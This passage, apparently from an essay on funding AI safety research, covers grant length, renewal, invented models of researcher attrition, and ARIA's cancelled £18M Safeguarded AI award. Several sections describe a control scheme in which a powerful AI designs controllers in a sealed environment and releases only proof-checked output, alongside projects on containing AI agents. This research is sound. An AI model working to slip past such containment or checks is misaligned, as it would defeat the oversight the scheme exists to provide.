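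Someone who disliked both annual applications and long commitments proposed monthly payments that continue by default, with occasional updates from the researcher. This would remove most of the paperwork and let the funder keep learning about the work. But how secure a researcher feels depends on how much notice she gets before the payments end. If the funder could end a monthly grant at any time, the researcher might have four weeks to find other work, unless the agreement specified a longer notice period.

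### Do short grants lead researchers to easier problems?

Wentworth also wrote *The Field of AI Alignment*, the essay in which Alice leaves a hard problem and Bob stays with an easy one. His argument depends on the claims that hard problems yield little at first and that researchers or their funders then give up on them. He believes that easier work already dominates the field, but says the essay will not try to prove it.

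Work on hard problems often produces little at first, but Wentworth describes exceptions. He thinks some people, especially physicists, see a way into the central problems almost at once. At a conference called ILLIAD, he met many researchers who were making progress on them and did not seem in danger of being driven out. On his account, a lack of early results may reflect a poor match between the person and the problem, in which case a longer grant would give Alice more time to be stuck.

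MIRI's work on logical uncertainty is a better case for patience, because it was making progress that reviewers missed in 2016. A researcher in that position needs either more time before the review or a reviewer who knows the subject unusually well.

There is some evidence from outside AI safety that funders abandon work without quick results, since the NIH renewed riskier lines of research less often. The LTFF's record is mixed. It supported Kosoy's theory for years, and it paid Wentworth to study agency when four of its six managers gave his 2021 application the highest possible score. But the fund chose to publicise these grants, and the researchers it turned down are harder to find. There may also be a subtler pressure on how researchers present their results. Habryka regretted that Turner had presented some results so formally that readers overestimated them, and said he had often seen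 this in academic work partly meant to make the field look respectable.

Even if people do leave hard problems faster, funders may not be the cause. In Wentworth's essay, Alice leaves on her own. Another character, Carol, glimpses the real difficulty, sees no way to begin and turns to something easier within seconds, well before any funder could have judged her work.

Some invented figures show why the cause matters. Suppose that ten people start on hard problems every year and ten on easy ones, and that 90 per cent of those on easy problems continue from each year to the next, compared with 60 per cent of those on hard ones. If a share *s* continues each year, the number of people in a group eventually settles at

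10 / (1 − *s*)

A hundred people will work on easy problems and 25 on hard ones, so 80 per cent of the field will be doing easy work.

Funders might be treating both groups alike. If they refuse 10 per cent of all renewals, and a third of the people on hard problems also give up voluntarily each year, the same 80 per cent of the field ends up on easy problems. If funders then stopped refusing anyone who works on a hard problem, that share would fall only to 77 per cent. But if nobody gives up voluntarily, and funders refuse 40 per cent of renewals for hard work and 10 per cent for easy work, the share is also 80 per cent, and equal treatment would bring it down to half. Longer grants would make a large difference in the second case and almost none in the first, but an outsider could not tell the two cases apart by counting researchers.

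To test the argument, someone would have to rate the difficulty of funded projects before the results were known, then record who applied to continue, whom the funders refused and where the others went. Without such data, the argument gives a plausible reason to worry about short grants but is a weak basis for deciding how long grants should be.

Wentworth wants the field to recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, and to let them form a community largely separate from the present one. He does not ask for longer grants. His proposal might help Ruth, the mathematician on the three-year grant, if it gave her more people who could read a half-finished proof, but she would still need funding while they read it.

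### What funders offer now

The UK government's AI Security Institute runs two funding programmes. Its Alignment Project has £27M and chose about 60 projects in its first round, an average of at most £450,000 each. The smaller Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers universities and non-profits between £50,000 and £200,000, according to the institute's *Grants* page.

As of November 2025, Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* was also open to individuals. Grants typically ranged from $10,000 to over $300,000, and they covered subjects including formal verification. OpenAI pays outside researchers through a fellowship that began in September 2026, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) reports. The table also includes Coefficient Giving's recent call for proposals and, for comparison, HHMI's award for younger biomedical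 scientists.

| Offer | Length | Payment | Reports | Renewal | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge Fund | – | Monthly, in arrears | Milestone reports, progress meetings | – | Agreed milestones |
| Secure AI Grant | Short or multi-year | May be in tranches that depend on progress | Brief regular updates | – | Agreed milestones |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Just under 5 months | Monthly stipend | – | – | A substantial result, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset |
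| Coefficient Giving's call, closed February 2026 | 6 months to 2 years | – | – | – | – |
| HHMI Freeman Hrabowski Scholars | 5 years | – | Midpoint evaluation | 5 more years after a successful evaluation | – |

The announcements of the Challenge Fund, the Secure AI Grant and the OpenAI fellowship do not mention renewal, which is probably what researchers planning beyond their first award most want to know about.

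A long grant can still involve frequent reviews. Foresight's tranches are stage gates, so researchers on a three-year project might have to justify it several times before the money ends. The Challenge Fund reimburses each month's costs after the recipient submits a report on its milestones. A team that verifies software could list the components it intends to finish. A theorist could promise a literature review in month two and a set of definitions in month four, but she would have difficulty predicting when she might find that the definitions are wrong. The institute may make one payment in advance in exceptional cases. Its staff also help shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, which could be a chance to agree on milestones that suit slow work.

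OpenAI's fellowship has the most obvious effect on the choice of topic, because a fellow must produce something substantial in less than five months. OpenAI also prefers work with a strong empirical basis, which is reasonable for a short programme that offers mentors and computing power. The fellowship is also a cheap first experiment in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's sense, since a funder can learn a good deal in five months about whether someone can do empirical research. The funder would learn much less about whether Ruth's approach to betting on unfinished calculations will eventually work, so she would be wise to apply with a different project.

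Fellowships also create demand for longer grants. In 2022 the LTFF paid $316,000 towards an eight-week programme that paired new alignment researchers with mentors. When the fund ran short of money the following summer, Habryka noted that many former participants had applied, hoping to continue their work. He considered their applications unusually good and very urgent.

OpenAI's fellows could face a similar problem this winter. Their fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Foresight's published deadlines fall at the end of each quarter, and Foresight aims to decide within eight weeks. If those dates still apply, a fellow who applies on 31 December may not hear until 25 February, almost three weeks after the stipend stops. To be reasonably sure of an answer in time, she would have had to apply by 30 September, 16 days into the fellowship.

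## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: a plan changed midway

A government agency with an agreed budget can offer researchers more security than a fund that depends on donations, but it can also change its plans. The UK set up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2022 to fund ambitious research. In 2024 ARIA began a £59M programme called Safeguarded AI, which will finish at the end of 2027. Around the application deadline in autumn 2025, it cancelled a planned award of £18M, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget. AI companies were progressing faster than ARIA had expected, and it thought they would soon produce much of what the award was meant to fund.

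### Guarantees instead of tests

David Dalrymple, a software engineer, designed the programme and became its first director. Developers usually test an AI model by giving it many questions and counting the unsafe answers. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, points out that a bad result proves there is a problem, but a clean one gives little reassurance, because users will try things the testers didn't. He wanted a guarantee of this form:

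for every *C* in *I*, P(unsafe outcome given *C*) ≤ *p*

Here *I* is the possibly infinite set of all plausible conditions in which someone might use the system, and *p* is a level of risk people have agreed to accept. Somebody also has to define "unsafe". In one of Dalrymple's examples, the chance that the AI harms a person who would have been fine if it had done nothing must be below one in 10,000. If the AI ran an electricity grid, a blackout it caused would count against it, but one that a storm would have caused anyway would not.

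Dalrymple called his proposed method a gatekeeper. Experts, with help from AI assistants, write a mathematical model of the grid and a safety specification. A powerful AI in a sealed environment then designs a controller for the grid and looks for a proof that the controller meets the specification. A simple program checks the proof, and only a controller that passes leaves the sealed environment. Finding the proof may be extremely hard, but checking it is mechanical, so people have to trust the model of the grid but not the AI that found the proof. If the model assumes that two power lines never fail together, the proof doesn't cover the case where they do.

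Dalrymple hoped a successful demonstration would persuade companies and governments to use the most advanced AI only through gatekeepers. He thought they might agree if the method could make the world safe from rogue AI within 15 years and deliver more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

### The plan and the £18M gate

ARIA divided the work into three technical areas.

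| Area | Task | Original schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Create languages for models, specifications and proofs, and software to handle them | Theory by September 2026, software by autumn 2027 |
| Machine learning | Train AI to write the models, find the proofs and design the controllers | One £18M award, from early 2026 to the end of 2027 |
| Applications | Try the method on problems such as energy grids and supply chains | Choose two to four fields in July 2026, finish products by the end of 2027 |

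Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists £14.2M in grants for the tools, for three to six teams over 27 or 30 months, with a stage gate after the first year to decide whether each project should continue. In the applications area, ARIA initially funded nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

The machine-learning area started more slowly. ARIA (2024) invited informal expressions of interest that August, but the first call for proposals did not open until the following April. ARIA wanted one UK non-profit to do all the work. The finished AI might be dangerous in the wrong hands, so the organisation would need excellent security and a board that answered to the public interest.

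The April call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £1M in total to up to five teams, each with one or two full-time staff. The teams would have three and a half months to write a full proposal, and the best proposal would win the £18M. ARIA hoped this would produce more careful plans and reduce the risk of the large award. It warned that it might fund nobody if no team gave it enough confidence.

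ARIA opened the main competition in June to everyone, including teams that had received nothing in the first phase. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for that second phase, allowed up to ten pages on the technical plan and up to 40 on the organisation. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6M from other funders. The winner would agree technical milestones with ARIA and send it a short report on progress and costs every quarter.

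Milestones can show that a team is falling behind, but a team can meet every milestone and still produce something nobody needs. ARIA partly anticipated this by asking applicants to choose a measure for each technical objective, record how well existing tools scored, and predict how their own work and general progress in AI would each change the scores. If ARIA had then repeated the test of existing tools every quarter with the newest models, it would have had a good warning that the team's work was becoming redundant.

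### "What if we just stop it right now?"

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from late November, Dalrymple described how the competition ended. Over the previous 12 months, every leading model had been more capable than he expected. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, had also exceeded expectations. He was responding to a trend across four or five models. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the capabilities the £18M was meant to develop, even without ARIA's funding.

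Dalrymple mentioned to ARIA's chief technology officer and to Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised that this was possible so close to the 1 October deadline. He quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

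No scheduled review led to this conversation, but ARIA was due to decide on the proposals soon. It had planned to review them by 27 October and notify applicants on 17 November. ARIA had reserved the right to reject every proposal, so it could have waited and done that. Cancelling was more honest, because rejections would have suggested that the proposals were poor, when in fact ARIA no longer wanted the work.

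The process was still rather limited. Everyone in Dalrymple's account worked for ARIA, although the call had promised both internal and external evaluators. Some applicants might have argued that general models would remain bad at, for example, reasoning consistently from an uncertain model of the world. With £18M at stake, they had a financial interest in saying so, but independent specialists could have assessed the same point without that interest. Getting two or three outside opinions would have taken perhaps a fortnight.

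Later evidence gives the forecast some support. *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan that Ammann published as director in May 2026, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help. The testers estimated that this would take human engineers between two and 17 weeks. The result is impressive evidence about programming, but weaker evidence about whether general AI models can write a trustworthy model of an electricity grid. Ammann still treats how much AI can help as an open question, because it depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are.

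She also says that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, a reason Dalrymple's interview leaves out. Better general models removed the need for one part of the programme, but the lower chance of agreement undermined its original goal. In November 2025 ARIA said that its belief in the vision had not changed. Six months later, Ammann had replaced the hoped-for agreement with the more modest aim of making society better able to withstand the harm AI might do.

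### What ended and what carried on

ARIA also dropped the planned second call for applications in physical systems such as grids and supply chains, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*.

| Part of the programme | What happened |
|---|---|
| £18M machine-learning award | Cancelled, and the money moved to tools |
| Second call for physical applications | Cancelled |
| Existing applications projects | Ran to their agreed end, with extensions possible for a few |
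| Contracts for tools | No change to funding or objectives |
| End of the programme | Still the end of 2027 |

ARIA therefore changed direction without breaking its existing contracts. The applications teams lost the chance to compete for more money, but ARIA had always intended to continue with only two to four fields, so several of the nine would probably have finished at this point anyway.

By August 2026, the project list for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* showed 15 of the 22 theory projects as active and seven as closed. The closed projects included Vanessa Kosoy's, on a mathematical theory of learning. Kosoy had by then worked on related questions with support from MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund and ARIA, which is a fairly typical way to fund slow theoretical work. The list doesn't include reasons for the closures, and some or all of the seven projects may have reached the end of their terms.

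The change also had some effect on teams whose contracts stayed the same. Under the old schedule, the machine-learning organisation would have approved the requirements for the new software in May 2026 and taken over its maintenance in 2027. When ARIA cancelled the award, the people building the tools lost their main customer and the organisation that was due to maintain their code. ARIA increased funding for the tools, which presumably helped, but Ammann lists maintenance after 2027 among the problems she has yet to solve.

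### Who paid for the change

Stopping at this point cost ARIA little. It had committed at most £1M to the first phase and kept the £18M, which would have been spent at £750,000 a month if spread evenly over two years. If ARIA had made the full award a year earlier and then changed its plan in the same way, about £9M would have been gone, and a new organisation would have had to dismiss its staff. The option to abandon the award was most valuable just before the large payment, and the slow start, which must have frustrated people at the time, kept that option open.

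The applicants gained less from the summer. They had to design an entire organisation, persuade other funders to promise £3.6M and, ideally, obtain written commitments from people they hoped to hire. ARIA had paid a handful of teams to do this. If it funded all five and spent the full £1M, each received £200,000 on average. Any other team worked at its own expense. ARIA had warned that it might choose nobody, but a team that reads such a warning will worry about whether its proposal is good enough, and probably won't ask whether the funder will still want the research in October.

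Dalrymple's interview covers only the funder's side of this. A team that has had a competition withdrawn may put less effort into its next proposal, or choose a funder known to be more predictable. ARIA could limit the damage by stating in advance what would make it cancel a competition, such as a general model passing a certain test before the deadline. Applicants could then make their own forecasts before spending the summer on a proposal.

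Public criticism of ARIA has mostly concerned other matters. In *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, Amin and Wichers question how grants to American companies benefit Britain. ARIA replied that more than 80 per cent of its funding goes to teams based in the UK. They also describe how the agency's founders deliberately spared it much of the usual red tape. That freedom is part of what worries ARIA's critics, but it also allowed ARIA to redirect £18M after two conversations. Under ordinary public spending rules, ARIA might have consulted the applicants, but it might also have made the award because the process had gone too far to stop.

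### Sprints for software, longer bets on theory

The revised programme has two areas, tools and applications. Ammann wants the tools to cover much more than the control of physical systems, including software, computer chips and scientific models. She compares the most ambitious version to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases, and calls this part of the programme a set of "long-horizon technical bets".

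Cybersecurity is now the programme's first application. AI is making attacks easier, and Dalrymple noted that researchers get feedback much faster in information technology than in physical infrastructure. There is also a precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme in which engineers proved mathematically that some software components were secure, including the core of an operating system. Professional attackers then tried to break into real machines that used these components, one of them a manned helicopter, but failed to compromise the verified parts. The effort of writing proofs grew quickly with the size of the software, however, and ARIA wants to know how far AI can reduce that effort.

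ARIA has given £22M to eight projects, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The teams work in eight-week sprints, which ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* presents as a way to keep adjusting their ambitions as AI improves. A separate team attacks each finished system. ARIA accepts new applications at any time and reviews them every quarter, according to its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5M to £3.5M for the current round.

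ARIA presents the eight-week sprints as a chance for a team to choose a harder or easier target, not as a new decision on whether to fund the team.

### Does faster AI progress call for shorter grants?

ARIA's experience seems to support a simple argument for funding quick work. If a project could lose its purpose at any time, a funder should prefer projects that finish soon. Suppose that work becomes moot, meaning that its success would no longer matter, with probability *h* each year. A project that takes *T* years then keeps, on average, this share of its value:

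(1 − *h*)^*T*

| | *h* = 10% | *h* = 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Share kept by a two-year project | 81% | 56% |
| Share kept by a six-year project | 53% | 18% |
| How much more the six-year project must be worth | 1.5 times | 3.2 times |

The last row assumes that both projects cost the same and have the same chance of success.

To use a forecast in this calculation, let *m* be the number of years within which the work has an even chance of becoming moot. If the yearly risk is constant, a project that takes *d* years longer than another must be worth 2^(*d*/*m*) times as much. If a six-year project is compared with a two-year one, *d* is four.

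| Even odds of becoming moot within | How much more the six-year project must be worth |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 times |
| 5 years | 1.7 times |
| 10 years | 1.3 times |
| 20 years | 1.15 times |

The median answer in MIRI's 2023 staff poll was nine years until AI matched humans across a wide range of tasks. If that would make a six-year project moot, the project needs to be worth about 1.4 times as much as the two-year one to justify choosing it. Whether advanced AI is ten or twenty years away should therefore hardly affect this choice. The case for the shorter project becomes strong only when the expected time to advanced AI is less than the length of the longer project. Even then, a funder who thinks a finished theory would be worth ten times as much as another benchmark should fund the theory in every row of the table.

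A forecast of human-level AI is also a poor guide to when a particular project will become moot. ARIA's machine-learning plan lost its purpose well before AI could do everything people can, because AI companies were improving the same capabilities for their own reasons. They had much less reason to develop a public language for safety specifications, which better models would make more useful. ARIA therefore responded to faster progress by moving £18M from machine learning to tools and the theory behind them. Its estimate of *h* had risen for the machine-learning work and probably fallen for the tools and theory.

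The argument also concerns the length of projects, which funders can't reduce by shortening grants. A six-year proof takes six years whether the money comes in one grant or six. Shorter grants let the funder stop paying if the work becomes moot. The table shows how many years of a six-year project the funder would expect to pay for, assuming the same cost every year.

| When the funder checks | *h* = 10% | *h* = 25% |
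|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 years | 6 years |
| Every two years | 4.9 years | 3.8 years |
| Every year | 4.7 years | 3.3 years |

Checking every two years saves more than four-fifths as much as checking every year. The check can also be much simpler than a renewal, because the funder only needs to ask whether the answer to the project's question would still matter. An outsider may be able to judge that without understanding a half-finished proof, and the researcher can't improve the verdict by rushing out a paper. A six-year grant that the funder can end only if the project's premise fails would therefore give the researcher most of the security of a long grant and the funder most of the saving from short ones. Even if the funder gave six months' notice before ending a grant, it would keep over four-fifths of the saving from two-yearly checks.

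Such a clause is open to abuse, because a funder who has lost interest in a project can always decide that circumstances have changed. Writing the premise into the grant at the start would be safer. Alex Altair argued in 2025 that he could learn nothing relevant from existing models, so a grant to him might state the premise that no current system shows the behaviour he studies. That premise is specific enough for him and the funder to argue about usefully.

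### Useful before it is finished, and faster with AI

The calculation so far assumes that an unfinished project has no value. If a third of the six-year project's value instead comes from a result in year two, and the rest at the end, it needs to be worth only 1.3 times as much as the quick project when *h* is 10 per cent, down from 1.5. When *h* is 25 per cent, it needs to be worth 1.8 times as much, down from 3.2.

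One of ARIA's applications teams, for example, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, and built a library and mathematical models of how those chains operate. ARIA dropped the next stage of funding for such work, but the team is still developing its ideas with industrial partners. A half-built theory may be harder to pass on, particularly if its author has never written down why earlier versions failed.

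AI may also speed up the slow project. If the six-year project runs at its normal pace for two years and twice as fast after that, it finishes in four years. It then keeps 66 per cent of its value when *h* is 10 per cent, and 32 per cent when *h* is 25 per cent. To match the two-year project, it has to be worth 1.2 or 1.8 times as much, respectively.

But a funder who expects this speed-up might reasonably wait for it before paying anyone, much as Dalrymple decided to wait for general models. The usual reply, that future AI researchers will do better with a human agenda to build on, is more convincing for definitions than for proofs. An AI system that is good at proofs might settle in an afternoon a lemma that would have taken Ruth, the mathematician studying bets on unfinished calculations, all spring. But somebody still has to define sensible odds on the 50th digit of pi before the system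 can prove that the definition is met. In ARIA's revised plan, too, people concentrate on the specifications and assumptions while AI searches for the proofs. A funder who expects rapid progress could ask Ruth to begin with her definitions and leave the routine lemmas until last.
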